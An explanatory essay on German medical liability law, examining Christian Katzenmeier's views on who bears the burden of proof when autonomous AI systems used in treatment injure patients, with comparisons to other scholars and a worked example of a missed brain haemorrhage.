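# Christian Katzenmeier on German medical liability and the burden of proof for AI errors

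## Who must prove what in a German medical liability case

Christian Katzenmeier is a German legal scholar who directs the Institute for Medical Law at the University of Cologne. His book *Arzthaftung* (2002), on doctors' liability, deals at length with the law of proof, and since 2019 he has also written on artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. In his chapter *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* (2024), he asks who is liable when an autonomous system used in treatment injures a patient. The chapter is a shortened and updated version of an article he published in 2021.

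An autonomous system here means one whose individual decisions its user neither determines nor can fully predict; the term does not imply personhood. The user is the doctor or hospital operator that uses the system in treatment, not its manufacturer. Germany had no liability rules specific to such systems when the chapter appeared, so an injured patient had to rely on general medical liability law. Much depends on proof under that law, and proof can be difficult. The patient may have been under anaesthetic at the decisive moment, and an expert looking back often cannot separate the effects of a mistake from the course of the illness.

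### Two claims and the facts behind them

An injured patient can claim damages in contract, in tort, or in both. In contract, § 630a of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) requires the treating party to meet the generally recognised professional standards of the time, and § 280(1) makes a party that breaches a contractual duty liable for the resulting loss. In tort, § 823(1) BGB requires anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's life, body or health to pay compensation. Heyers (2012) explains in *Einführung in das Arzthaftungsrecht* that the two claims exist alongside each other, and the duties behind them largely coincide. Patients who have no contract, as can happen in an emergency, need the claim in tort.

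The contract rules took effect on 26 February 2013, when the Patients' Rights Act inserted §§ 630a to 630h into the code. In its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechte von Patientinnen und Patienten* (2012), the federal government (Bundesregierung) complained that the essentials of medical liability were judge-made law, which patients found hard to know and to enforce. §§ 630a and 630b define the treatment contract and tie it to the general law of services. §§ 630c to 630e deal with cooperation, consent and what the doctor has to tell the patient, §§ 630f and 630g with medical records and the right to see them, and § 630h with the burden of proof. The legislature mostly codified what the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) had already decided. Neuefeind (2019), in *Der Behandlungsvertrag*, a commentary on these sections, reports Katzenmeier's opinion that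 the motive for codifying was chiefly political.

The German Civil Code contains no general rule on who must prove what. According to Katzenmeier's essay *Beweislast*, an early draft stated that each party must prove the facts required by the legal rule it relies on, but this provision was left out because it seemed self-evident. The principle still applies, so a patient claiming damages must prove a treatment error (a breach of the professional standard), an injury to life, body or health, and that the error caused the injury.

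A doctor is liable only if they were also at fault, through intent or negligence, since German law does not impose liability merely because treatment went badly. In tort the patient must prove fault, but in contract § 280(1) BGB requires the party in breach to show that it was not responsible for the breach. It has been unclear for decades whether this reversal of the burden of proof applies to doctors. Spickhoff (2024), in *Die Reform der Arzthaftung im europäischen Umfeld*, recounts that in 1992 the commission revising the law of obligations described medical liability as an exception, but thought it too early to legislate the exception and drafted the rule without it. The commission insisted that it did not mean to reject existing practice. The 2013 Act left the question open because the answer makes so little difference.

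This is probably because courts measure negligence by an objective professional standard. A doctor who falls below that standard has almost always been negligent too, and a doctor who meets it has committed no breach for which fault could be presumed. The parties therefore argue over whether there was a treatment error and what it caused, and § 280(1) does not help a patient who cannot prove an error.

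### How sure the court must be

The standard of proof sets how convinced the court must be before it treats a fact as proved. The burden of proof matters only if the court is still not convinced after considering all the evidence. It then determines which party loses.

The ordinary standard of proof comes from § 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure (Zivilprozessordnung, ZPO), which requires the judge to decide whether an assertion is true. In a statement for the health committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, Katzenmeier (2026) explains that the courts require a degree of certainty that is sufficient for practical life and silences doubt without excluding it altogether. Scientific proof is unnecessary and purely theoretical doubts do not count, but a mere preponderance of probability is not enough.

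§ 287 ZPO sets a lower standard of proof, under which preponderant probability is enough. The treatment error, the first injury to the patient's health and the causal link between them fall under § 286. The later consequences of that injury and the amount of the loss fall under § 287. If a surgeon carelessly cuts a nerve, the patient must fully prove the careless cut, the nerve damage and the link between them, but the lower standard applies to whether the damage later led the patient to lose a job.

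In contract cases, some scholars treat the breach of duty alone as the ground of liability, so that even the link between error and injury would fall under § 287. Katzenmeier considers this incompatible with current law, because the BGH has long held that contract and tort must define the ground of liability in the same way, and the legislature based § 630h BGB on the same assumption. He also opposes the proposal, before the Bundestag in 2026, to lower the standard of proof by statute.

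Judges seldom have reliable percentages to work with, but suppose a court thinks it 70 per cent likely that an error caused the injury. That is not proof under § 286, so whichever party bears the burden of proof, patient or doctor, loses on the same evidence.

### The five paragraphs of § 630h

§ 630h BGB changes the starting position in five situations. Four of its paragraphs contain statutory presumptions, which the treating side can rebut under § 292 ZPO by proving the opposite. Because it must fully convince the court and not merely raise doubts, these presumptions in effect reverse the burden of proof.

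Paragraph 1 concerns fully controllable risks ("fully manageable" in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation). The patient must prove that a general treatment risk materialised, that the treating side could have fully controlled it, and that it led to the injury, since the court does not presume causation. The court then presumes a treatment error. To rebut the presumption, the treating side must prove that it committed no error. The rule rests on the idea that some dangers come from how a hospital or practice is run and have little to do with the unpredictability of the human body.

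Courts developed this rule long before AI, in disputes about equipment, hygiene and the positioning of patients. In a case about a defective anaesthetic machine, reported in 1980 and cited by Neuefeind, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm required the hospital operator to show that none of the people through whom it performed the contract was to blame for the defect. The patient did not have to find out who had neglected the machine. In 1984 the BGH likewise required a hospital and its doctors, in a case about injuries from lying wrongly on the operating table, to prove that they had positioned the patient carefully and checked the position. In 2007 it held doctors liable for an abscess that followed injections at a medical practice. The bacteria had come from an assistant, and so from an area that hygiene could control, and the doctors could not show that they were free of fault for the lapses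 in hygiene.

Courts apply the presumption only to risks that the treating side could fully control. In 1995 the BGH refused to shift the burden of proof for a positioning injury because the patient had a rare physical anomaly that the doctors could not have recognised beforehand. The treating side must use devices that match the state of medical knowledge, have them serviced regularly, train its staff and monitor the devices' operation, but it does not guarantee that they will work faultlessly. Rütz (2017), in lecture slides on medical liability, adds that it is not liable for undetected manufacturing defects. Katzenmeier accordingly confines the presumption to device failures that the treating side could have avoided. Whether the presumption can cover an autonomous system at all is disputed.

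Paragraph 2 assigns the burden of proof directly, without a presumption. The treating side must prove that it obtained the patient's consent and informed the patient as § 630e requires, orally, in good time and in terms the patient could understand. This rule applies whenever the patient disputes one of these points. If the information was deficient, the treating side can still argue that the patient would have agreed anyway, but it must prove that too.

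Under paragraph 3, the court presumes that a medically necessary and important measure was not carried out if the treating side failed to record the measure and its result, or did not keep the file for the ten years that § 630f normally requires. Evidence such as a nurse's testimony can rebut this presumption if it convinces the court that the measure was carried out. The presumption covers only the omission. An omitted measure is often a treatment error, but the patient must still prove that the omission caused harm, unless another paragraph eases that burden.

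Paragraph 4 applies where the person giving the treatment was not qualified for it, such as a trainee who operated without the necessary experience. The court presumes that the lack of qualification caused the injury, and the treating side must prove that it did not, for example by showing that the same complication would have occurred with an experienced surgeon.

Paragraph 5, on gross treatment errors, matters most in litigation. A gross error is a clear breach of established medical rules that seems incomprehensible from an objective medical viewpoint, because a doctor simply must not make it. The patient must prove such an error, and the error must be generally capable of causing the kind of injury that occurred. The court then presumes that it did cause the injury, and the treating side must prove that it did not. Paragraph 1, by contrast, presumes only the error, so the patient must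 still prove causation.

The second sentence of paragraph 5 extends the rule to simple failures to obtain or preserve medical findings. It applies if the missing finding would with sufficient probability have called for action, and if failing to take that action would have been a gross error.

A 2004 BGH decision described by Spickhoff shows how hard this presumption is to rebut. A clinic treating a woman for several fractures after an accident missed a fracture of her pelvic ring through a simple failure to obtain the necessary findings. After about four weeks, the staff had her walk without crutches. The bone healed slightly out of place and left her in lasting pain. The expert put the likelihood that a timely diagnosis would have made no difference to the healing at up to 90 per cent. The regional court dismissed the claim, and the appeal court awarded 3,000 euros for the delay and the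 unnecessary pain. The BGH held that the clinic also bore the burden of proof on causation for the lasting harm, and that a likelihood of up to 90 per cent was not enough to discharge it.

### What justifies a shift of the burden

In the essay for Prütting, Katzenmeier argues that when the evidence cannot settle the facts, the court still has to distribute a risk between two parties. It needs independent reasons for doing so, which it must draw from the values of the substantive law, so the burden of proof is more than a tie-breaker. In the 2026 statement he says more directly that burden rules usually rest on considerations of substantive justice, which make the judgments based on those rules just in their own way.

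A judge may not shift the burden of proof just because one patient's case seems hard. The BGH accepted this in its 2004 judgment on the pelvic fracture, when it abandoned an older formula. That formula had promised patients an "easing" of proof "up to" a reversal and had seemed to leave the choice to the trial judge. Katzenmeier considers fairness alone too weak a basis even for a general rule. In his view, the risk of failing to prove something should follow the duties the doctor has assumed, and courts should ask whether the doctor increased the danger and could control the course of events. Otherwise, he argues, the law of proof indirectly makes doctors liable for the success of the treatment.

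By that measure, the justification for reversing the burden of proof after gross errors is uncertain. The BGH reasons that a grave error widens or shifts the range of possible causes and so makes the events harder to reconstruct. Katzenmeier considers this little more than an appeal to fairness. He points out that simple errors can obscure the events just as much, and perhaps more, since they are less conspicuous. He still accepts the rule, provided that courts weigh all the relevant criteria together when they apply it. Spickhoff is more critical. He knows of no other country that has adopted the rule, and he quotes Katzenmeier's 2002 book as conceding that it always comes down to a decision in equity, which is hard to reconcile with the later essay.

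Codification has not settled how the reversal of the burden of proof is justified, because § 630h governs only the contractual claim. In tort the reversal is still judge-made, and courts have extended it well beyond doctors. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied it to a pharmacist in 2013 and to a farrier in 2016, and the BGH applied it to a vet in 2016 and to a home emergency call service in 2017. Staff of the call service had found a client on the floor, sat him on a couch and left without calling a doctor; two days later a clinic diagnosed a stroke. Katzenmeier objects that the difficulty of proof there came from the circumstances of one case and was not typical of such claims. He adds that the reversal would have no limit if a gross breach of any professional duty to protect life and health were enough, since every contract obliges the parties to respect each other's legally protected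 interests.

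## Does the presumption for fully controllable risks cover AI?

A court can presume a treatment error only if the user may have breached a duty to the patient. Katzenmeier starts from the duties that apply to all medical equipment. The user must keep devices up to date, service and monitor them, train in their use, and follow the operating instructions exactly.

Users must employ devices in a way that avoids harm as far as possible, and Katzenmeier holds that the unpredictability of AI makes this duty considerably stricter. He does not list the extra steps. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025), the Bundesärztekammer, Germany's national medical association, tells doctors to learn how a system works and where it can go wrong, to follow the manufacturer's maintenance instructions, for instance by installing relevant updates, and to check the system's recommendations for plausibility.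 In a chapter of *Der Einsatz von KI & Robotik in der Medizin* (edited by Ruschemeier and Steinrötter, 2024), Jan Eichelberger, a law professor in Hannover, also expects closer monitoring. He adds that medical device law forbids doctors to use a device if they have reason to suspect that it endangers patients more than medical science can justify.

Stricter duties do not make the doctor a guarantor. Katzenmeier quotes the legal scholar Dieter Giesen, who wrote in 1982 that a doctor is no "technician in a doctor's coat". A user who meets all these requirements does not breach a duty merely by using an autonomous system.

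Avoiding AI does not necessarily reduce a doctor's legal risk. Katzenmeier notes that a doctor who forgoes an available system may have to justify that choice if the system offers more safety than human action, but he does not turn this into a general duty to use AI. For Eichelberger, much depends on how established the system is. No doctor has to use a method that is still new, but once a system has become standard, working without it can be an error. Even then, doctors owe what is possible and reasonable in the circumstances, not the best conceivable treatment. A hospital need not buy every new device, though it may have to tell patients that a clearly better method is available elsewhere.

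### Katzenmeier's argument

The argument depends on the system's autonomy. In *Haftung für Schäden durch KI in der Medizin*, Katzenmeier (2023) points out that not even the programmer can reliably predict an autonomous system's decisions.

Under § 630h(1) BGB, the presumption applies only to risks that the treating side could fully control. Katzenmeier does not consider a hospital's control over whether to use a system sufficient. The hospital must have been able to control the system fully in the specific situation, and the system's autonomy rules this out. He therefore applies the presumption only if the device failed in a way that the treating side could have avoided. The court then presumes that the treating side neglected its duty to keep the device safe.

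It is easy to accept that control over the decision to use a system is not enough. A hospital can always decide not to operate, give an injection or switch on a machine. If that were enough, nearly every risk of treatment would count as fully controllable, and the rule that patients must prove errors would rarely apply. The BGH's 1995 judgment on the patient with a rare physical anomaly supports this. The doctors had decided to operate and had chosen the patient's position, yet the burden of proof stayed with the patient.

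The requirement of full control in the concrete situation is harder to reconcile with the older equipment cases. In the Hamm case about the anaesthetic machine, the patient did not have to explain how the defect had come about. Katzenmeier's test, read strictly, would remove much of that relief, because a patient who has to prove that the hospital could have avoided this particular failure has almost proved the error that the court is supposed to presume.

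One solution, which Katzenmeier does not spell out, is for the court to look at the kind of failure. If servicing, correct settings or an update would normally prevent that kind of failure, the patient has shown a controllable risk, and the court can presume that the hospital neglected the precaution. The patient then does not need to know what the hospital's technicians did.

The claim that autonomy excludes control is also too broad. Eichelberger denies full control only insofar as the system's behaviour rests on its "intelligence". An AI system can also fail because someone has connected it to the wrong scanner or entered the wrong settings, which are ordinary equipment faults.

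A hospital that cannot predict an output may still be able to stop it from harming anyone. Katzenmeier observes that AI decisions in medicine are almost always carried out by humans. The Bundesärztekammer cites the German ordinance on lung cancer screening, which requires doctors to assess the CT image first without detection software and then with it. A hospital that follows this procedure controls part of the risk, though not the system. Katzenmeier could reply that if the human check fails, the patient can rely on the doctor's own error and does not need the presumption. His argument is therefore strongest for machines that act without a human in between. He mentions one, the surgical robot STAR, which performed a keyhole operation without human help in 2022.

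### Brand's and Zech's objections

In a 2019 article on liability for robots in medicine and care, Oliver Brand takes the opposite view of § 630h(1). Katzenmeier cites him in a footnote without giving his reasons. Eichelberger lists other authors who would apply the presumption to AI, as well as Gerald Spindler, who would not, and Beck and Faber, who leave the question open.

The rule's purpose is one argument for applying the presumption to AI, although this is an inference and not necessarily Brand's reasoning. Eichelberger explains that the treating side bears the burden of proof because it is closer than the patient to risks that do not come from the unpredictability of the human body. A wrong AI output does not come from the patient's body either, and the hospital chose the system, configured it and holds the records.

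Eichelberger nevertheless leans against applying the presumption to AI. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning system does, so in his view the presumption's justification is missing, and applying it could discourage innovation. He compares the risk to that of working with other people, since an assistant's error of judgement does not in itself show that the doctor in charge was careless. The comparison favours hospitals less than it seems to, because a hospital is liable for its assistants' negligence as if it were its own, whereas Katzenmeier holds that a machine cannot be at fault.

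Eichelberger (2024) is more cautious in *Rechtliche Aspekte des Einsatzes von KI bei der medizinischen Behandlung*, a set of lecture slides for a medical audience, and calls it at least doubtful that AI satisfies the premise of the rule. That seems about right. The word "fully" in the statute favours Katzenmeier, but the purpose of the rule gives his opponents some support, and neither he nor Eichelberger cites a judgment that settles the matter.

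Herbert Zech goes further in an expert opinion for the 73rd German Jurists' Conference. According to Katzenmeier, Zech bases the user's liability on the system's autonomy itself, so that using such a system is already a breach of duty. The patient would not need a presumption of error and would only have to prove that the hospital used the system and that this caused the injury. Katzenmeier replies that this is incompatible with the fault principle, because a user who could not have recognised the system's error has not breached the duty of care under §§ 630a(2) and 276 BGB.

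This reply does not fully answer the objection, because Zech locates the breach earlier, in the conscious decision to use a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Eichelberger gives a better answer when he rejects Zech's related claim that self-learning products are defective by design. Tort law requires a comparison of risks and benefits, not absolute safety, and that comparison can go against a particular system without ruling out all of them in advance. Katzenmeier's remark about safer AI supports this. If using AI were always a breach, and failing to use a safer system could be one too, a doctor might have no lawful option. Zech's idea is easier to defend as a proposal for legislation, because a legislature can impose liability without fault.

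### Opacity and the value of the presumption

A system is autonomous if nobody can reliably predict what it will do, and opaque if nobody can explain why it did it. Eichelberger's example of opacity is a system that identifies skin cancer very accurately but without explanation. Katzenmeier's 2023 chapter lists low transparency as a separate risk, alongside autonomy and the networking of systems, but his argument on § 630h(1) relies only on autonomy.

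Katzenmeier is probably right to leave opacity out of this question. A neural network that stops learning once installed may give the same answer to the same image every time. The hospital can test it on thousands of old scans to find out how often it errs, even if nobody can explain a single answer. Ordinary machines also break down for reasons no expert can reconstruct. In Katzenmeier's theory of proof, the burden does not shift to the hospital merely because the facts are hard to establish, but that difficulty is hardly a reason to keep the burden on the patient.

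Opacity can still reduce control indirectly. The Bundesärztekammer warns that opacity makes a system's analyses harder to check, so nobody can rule out accidentally wrong or even manipulated results. A doctor who cannot follow how the system reached its result has to examine the scan independently. If the doctor cannot do that, the hospital loses one of its safeguards, and the case comes closer to the one Katzenmeier has in mind.

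The dispute over the presumption affects the outcome only if nobody can establish what went wrong. Even if § 630h(1) applied, the hospital could rebut the presumption by proving that it had serviced and checked the system and instructed its staff, so a hospital with good records would usually win on either view. If the hospital had demonstrably neglected the system, it would be in breach whether or not the presumption applied.

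Records will therefore matter a great deal. According to the Bundesärztekammer, the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. The lawyer Thomas Ritter (2025) explains in *KI im Krankenhaus*, a webinar for Berlin hospitals, that when a hospital buys a system for analysing images, the deployer is the hospital, not the doctor who feeds in the images.

### A missed brain haemorrhage

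Radiologists already use AI to find bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The Bundesärztekammer describes systems that flag suspicious images for a radiologist to analyse urgently, which is especially useful at night. Suppose a woman comes to a hospital one night after a fall. The system detects no bleeding, her scan goes to the back of the queue, and a radiologist finds the haemorrhage only in the morning. She suffers lasting brain damage. Suppose also that sorting scans this way met the professional standard.

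The patient's contract is with the hospital operator. Whatever went wrong, she must convince the court that the delay injured her, unless the error was gross. Katzenmeier does not discuss such a case, so the answer has to be inferred from his position and the general rules.

If the patient can prove that the hospital skipped an update correcting the system's tendency to miss small bleeds, she has proved an error and needs no presumption, because installing relevant updates is part of maintaining the system. If she can prove only that the update would normally have prevented this kind of failure, Katzenmeier's exception for avoidable failures should help her. The hospital must then prove that it committed no error, for instance by showing that it had installed the update in time.

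She must also prove that the updated system would have detected the bleed and that earlier treatment would have spared her the damage. Experts could settle the first point by running the same scan through both versions, but the second is a medical question and often harder to prove. If the hospital had ignored an urgent warning from the manufacturer, a court might find a gross error, and the hospital would then have to disprove causation.

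Now suppose that the hospital had installed every update and followed every instruction, and that the model failed on a rare pattern of bleeding that no reasonable test would have revealed. If all this is proven, the burden of proof no longer matters. For Katzenmeier, the hospital has breached no duty, so the patient has no claim against it. If Brand is right, the court presumes an error, but the hospital rebuts the presumption by proving the care it took. Only Zech's view would make the hospital liable. Under the other two, the patient has to turn to the manufacturer.

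The result is different if the cause remains unknown. Suppose the system's log is lost, and the experts cannot say whether the software was out of date, someone had entered the wrong settings or the model had erred. In Katzenmeier's view, the patient must show that the failure was avoidable, and she loses because she cannot. If the presumption covers AI as it covers other equipment, the hospital must prove that it committed no error. Since it cannot prove this either, the patient only has to prove causation.

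The rule on missing records in § 630h(3) will probably not help the patient, since it concerns medical measures missing from her file, not a program's technical log. Katzenmeier's position therefore has the awkward consequence that a hospital without a log may do better than one whose log shows a skipped update, unless the court holds the loss of the log against it.

Finally, suppose a radiologist examined the scan at once but overlooked an obvious bleed because the system had reported none. This is the doctor's own error, for which the hospital is liable, and § 630h(1) is irrelevant. The patient must prove that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, which should be fairly easy if the scan still exists. The doctor cannot blame the software; the Bundesärztekammer requires doctors to check such results for plausibility and warns of "automation bias", or blind trust in a system's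 suggestions.

Doctors may normally rely on a colleague from another speciality unless the colleague's mistakes are obvious. In his chapter, Eichelberger leaves open whether a general practitioner may rely on a skin cancer app in the same way. In his slides he answers no under current law, because a general practitioner who uses the app is treating the patient alone. Even if such reliance were allowed, it would not help the radiologist, who was working in their own field and missed something obvious. If the court considers the mistake a gross error, the hospital must prove that the brain damage would have occurred even with prompt treatment.

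### Informing the patient

A patient who cannot prove a treatment error may still have a claim if she was not told enough about the AI. § 630e BGB requires the treating party to explain everything that matters for her consent, including the risks and, in some cases, the alternatives. The treating party must prove that it did so.

The leading judgment on new methods concerns Robodoc, a computer-controlled surgical robot that remained in use until 2004. In 2006 the BGH held (BGHZ 168, 103) that doctors may use a new method only after weighing its expected benefits and its known and suspected drawbacks against standard treatment. Greater risks need a justification, such as a better chance of recovery or the special features of the case. Doctors must tell the patient that the method is new and may carry unknown risks. The patient can then choose between the conventional treatment with its known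 risks and the new one with its promised advantages.

Katzenmeier applies this to AI, saying that as long as its use is a new method, doctors must tell patients so and explain the risks, including the possibility of unknown ones. Robodoc was not autonomous. According to Eichelberger's slides, it carried out steps that doctors had defined in advance, so the judgment covers AI because AI is new rather than because it is unpredictable.

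If a properly informed patient consents and a previously unknown risk then materialises, the doctor has not breached the duty to inform. But new findings about risks oblige the doctor to reconsider the method and, if necessary, stop using it. Eichelberger takes both points from BGH judgments of 2007.

An AI system cannot take over the conversation with the patient, because § 630e(2) requires an oral explanation by the treating person or someone with the necessary training. But it can help prepare that conversation. According to the Bundesärztekammer, some patients already ask a chatbot on a tablet about their anaesthetic or operation and then discuss what remains unclear with a doctor.

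Katzenmeier leaves open whether, and how far, doctors must still mention the risk that comes from AI's autonomy once AI is no longer new. He writes that they must if the risk is relevant to the patient's freedom to decide. This is the right criterion, but he does not say when it is met.

Eichelberger advises doctors to disclose the use of AI for the time being, even if it adds no risk, because long-term experience is lacking, patients may expect conventional treatment, and many may distrust AI. He also points to the model professional code for doctors, which requires them to explain the special features of fully remote treatment. A doctor who stays silent could argue that the patient would have agreed anyway, but Eichelberger expects this defence usually to fail, because fear of treatment by an autonomous machine can create a genuine conflict over whether to consent. Most of his reasons will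 lose force as patients get used to AI. Whether autonomy alone then matters to a patient's decision will probably depend on whether the system makes more mistakes than a doctor, or different ones.

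## Liability for the machine's conduct and the disputed liability gap

If a hospital were liable for an AI system as it is for its staff, a patient injured by the system could win even when the hospital had used it with due care. Scholars have proposed extending existing rules to machines by analogy. Katzenmeier examines three such extensions, based on the rules for people who help to perform a contract, people who carry out a task for someone else, and animals.

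### The contractual assistant

Under § 278 BGB, a party to a contract is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract, however carefully it chose them. This makes a hospital liable for its assistants' negligence.

Gunther Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, wants to extend this rule to autonomous software. He means software that chooses between alternatives by optimising several criteria, and whose behaviour a programmer can correct but can neither predict nor explain afterwards. According to the prevailing view, only people can act, so a court has to look for a breach of contract in the operator's own conduct. If the operator can show that it breached no duty, the customer bears the loss. Teubner finds this liability gap hard to tolerate and expects it to widen as businesses hand more tasks to software.

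Teubner argues mainly from equal treatment. A business that uses a person for a task is liable under § 278 for that person's breaches of duty, so it should not escape liability by giving the same task to a machine. Teubner believes that an assistant under § 278 needs legal capacity, so he would grant software a limited legal status suited to its role, but not full legal personhood. In his view, companies can act only because society attributes actions to them, and society can do the same with software. He does not claim that software thinks or feels.

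Marietta Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, replies that partial legal capacity is neither necessary nor suitable for addressing the risks Teubner describes. Philipp Hacker, in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, also considers applying § 278 by analogy, but distinguishes between full, medium and weak autonomy. Katzenmeier cites him as a supporter of the analogy for fully autonomous systems.

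Katzenmeier rejects the analogy. He reports the objection that a machine without legal capacity cannot have duties, so it cannot commit a breach for which the hospital could answer. His chapter in *Die Macht der Algorithmen* (2023), edited by Grundmann, Hey and colleagues, mentions the reply that this is circular, since the dispute is about whether to give machines such a status. He therefore bases his rejection mainly on fault. Courts measure negligence by an objective standard, but in his view fault always keeps a subjective element, and nobody can reproach a machine. For this he cites, among others, Luisa Mühlböck and Jochen Taupitz (2021), in *Haftung für Schäden durch KI in der Medizin*.

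This reading is faithful to § 278, which requires fault. But the subjective element hardly ever matters when a human doctor falls below the professional standard, and Katzenmeier does not explain why it should be decisive for a machine. Teubner expects little difficulty here because private law now measures fault so objectively.

Treating machines and human staff equally would help patients only to a limited extent, because a hospital is liable for a radiologist's mistakes only when they are careless. If a careful radiologist would also have missed a bleed, the patient would have no claim, whether a radiologist or the system missed it. Courts would therefore still need a standard of care for machines, and the obvious one is what a competent human would have done.

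### The tortious assistant

Under § 831 BGB, anyone who appoints another person to carry out a task is liable if that assistant unlawfully injures a third party in carrying it out. The wording does not require the assistant to be at fault, which Katzenmeier considers decisive. He reports that philosophers of information ascribe accountability, but not full responsibility, to today's systems. He concludes that, in legal terms, a machine can act unlawfully but cannot be culpable, so it can count as a "mechanical" assistant. He cites resolutions of the 2022 German Jurists' Conference to the same effect.

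According to Katzenmeier's footnotes, Renate Schaub and Oliver Brand disagree, and Tobias Voigt has doubts because AI is not a legal subject. Their objection has some force. Someone acts unlawfully by violating a legal norm, and if a machine cannot have contractual duties because it has no legal personality, it is hard to see how it could have duties in tort. Katzenmeier's 2024 chapter treats the lack of legal capacity as a reason against applying § 278 but not against applying § 831. He would be more consistent if he dropped the point and relied on fault alone, as his argument allows.

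Katzenmeier offers a historical answer in a footnote. One model for § 831 was the Roman rule that made the head of a household liable for wrongs committed by a slave, who also had no legal capacity. This shows that legal capacity is not required, though a slave, unlike a machine, could understand a prohibition. A court could avoid the problem by asking whether the conduct would have been unlawful if a human assistant had done it. He does not propose this test, but it would fit his approach.

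Section 831 presumes that the employer selected or supervised the assistant carelessly. Its weakness is that the employer can escape liability by proving that it took care or that the harm would have occurred anyway. Katzenmeier expects users of autonomous systems to succeed with this exculpation defence as a rule, because they cannot influence what the system does and so can usually show that they did everything required of them. He would like to abolish the defence.

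Until then, the presumption may help patients more than he suggests. In the haemorrhage example, the log is lost and nobody can establish whether the software was up to date. A hospital that cannot prove careful supervision in such a case cannot exculpate itself on that ground. The patient would have to show that the system's conduct was unlawful and caused her injury, but not which precaution the hospital had neglected. Katzenmeier does not draw this inference, but if it holds, § 831 would soften the odd result that a hospital can be better off without a log than with one.

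### The animal keeper

Some scholars compare autonomous systems with animals, whose behaviour their keepers cannot fully predict either. Under § 833 BGB, the keeper of an animal is in principle strictly liable for the harm it does. But the keeper of a domestic animal that serves their occupation or livelihood, such as a farmer's cow, can avoid liability by proving due care.

Katzenmeier thinks courts may not extend the strict rule by analogy. In German law, strict liability is an exception to the fault principle, and the BGH accepts it only where the legislature has expressly ordered it. Courts could in principle extend the rule on working animals, because it rests on presumed fault. He rejects this too, arguing that animals react by instinct, whereas autonomous systems choose between options. According to the 2023 chapter, these systems also act in someone else's interest and under instructions,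 like human assistants. Brand wants the legislature to add a § 833a to the code.

The contrast between instinct and decision is debatable, since a program that classifies scans does not obviously deliberate more than a dog does. But the choice between § 831 and the rule on working animals makes little practical difference, because both presume fault and let a careful hospital rebut the presumption. Only the strict rule would give the patient a claim against a hospital that had taken due care, and a court cannot extend that rule to machines.

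### The manufacturer before the reform

A patient who cannot recover damages from the hospital can seek them from the manufacturer. Katzenmeier finds no special liability rules in the EU's Medical Device Regulation or the German act implementing it, so he relies on two general grounds. The Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz), which he analysed as it stood before the reform of 2026, makes a manufacturer liable without fault if a defect in its product injures someone. § 823(1) BGB requires fault but imposes duties on the manufacturer that continue after the sale.

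The Act defined a product as a movable thing, and lawyers disagreed over whether that included data, software supplied online and other purely digital goods. Opponents of including software argued that it is merely an intellectual achievement without physical form. The 2023 chapter cites a 2021 judgment of the European Court of Justice as supporting this view. Katzenmeier nevertheless favours including software because the Act is meant to protect people from dangerous products. This seems right, since a patient's protection should not depend on whether a faulty program came inside a scanner or as a download.

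The patient also had to show a defect, meaning that the product did not offer the safety people were entitled to expect. Applying this test to an autonomous system requires something to compare it with. In the 2023 chapter Katzenmeier accepts that a system is defective if it is less safe than a similar system controlled by humans. Beyond that, he thinks a machine can hardly be compared with a careful person, because the manufacturer programs only the system's basic behaviour, not its decisions in particular situations. He considers comparing the system with other AI systems instead, and leaves the courts to define the standard in each case.

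Comparing a system with radiologists is difficult because it may find more haemorrhages than they do and still miss one that any radiologist would have seen. If courts compared systems only with each other, they could hardly find the first of its kind defective, and they would never treat a weakness that all systems shared as a defect.

Under § 1(4) of the Act, the patient had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. With ordinary goods, a defect is often visible or an expert can find it. Katzenmeier points out that finding one takes much more effort with AI, where the defect may lie in a faulty control algorithm, a badly designed neural network or incomplete training data. Hospitals also connect AI systems to other systems and data sources, so the mistake may have started in one of those. A program that detects haemorrhages might receive a corrupted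 image from another company's scanner through an archive run by a third company. The patient would have to find out which company caused the failure before she knew whom to sue.

The manufacturer escaped liability even for a proven defect if the product did not have the defect when it came onto the market, or if the state of science and technology at that time did not allow anyone to detect it. Lawyers call the second exception the development-risk defence. Katzenmeier reports the view that these exceptions exclude from liability exactly the risks that come from an autonomous system's unpredictable behaviour.

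Several scholars object. Katzenmeier quotes Teubner's remark that the unpredictability is itself "programmed", cites Zech, who sees a design defect, and also refers to Mühlböck and Taupitz. Their objection is persuasive within limits. A manufacturer that sells a learning system knows that the system will sometimes err, even if the manufacturer cannot predict when. Whether this makes the system defective depends on how often it errs and how serious the errors are. If the known error rate is unacceptable, the defect was detectable and the defence should fail. If the rate is acceptable, there is no defect and the manufacturer does not need the defence. The objection does not cover undetectable weaknesses, such as the rare pattern of bleeding in the haemorrhage example, where the defence left the patient without a claim under the Act.

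Producer liability under § 823(1) BGB fills part of the disputed gap. After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor its products for previously unknown dangers and, if necessary, warn users or recall the product. For an autonomous system, Katzenmeier requires the manufacturer to follow public sources, check how the system learns and, where data protection law allows, check the data it learns from. The duty extends to dangers that arise only in combination with other companies' products, as the BGH held in a case about accessories for a Honda motorcycle. A manufacturer that learned of missed haemorrhages at one hospital and did not warn the others could therefore be liable to a later patient, though not to the first.

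The BGH also requires the manufacturer to disprove its fault, a rule that goes back to a case about a poultry vaccine. This does not help the injured party if the system's error was unforeseeable and unavoidable, because the manufacturer can then show that it was not at fault.

### Is there a gap?

Katzenmeier concludes that claims against doctors and hospitals regularly fail because the user of the AI was not at fault. Claims against manufacturers under the Product Liability Act do not require fault, but they are hard to enforce because the patient must prove the defect and causation, and the manufacturer may have a defence. He notes that experts speak of a "liability gap".

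Katzenmeier considers the term "liability gap" misleading because it suggests that everyone who suffers a loss must have a claim against somebody. The law starts from the opposite principle, *casum sentit dominus*, which means that an accidental loss stays with the person who suffers it. Liability law exists to determine when someone else has to pay. In his view, a loss should shift to another person only if that person caused it unlawfully and through their own fault, or is responsible for a special danger.

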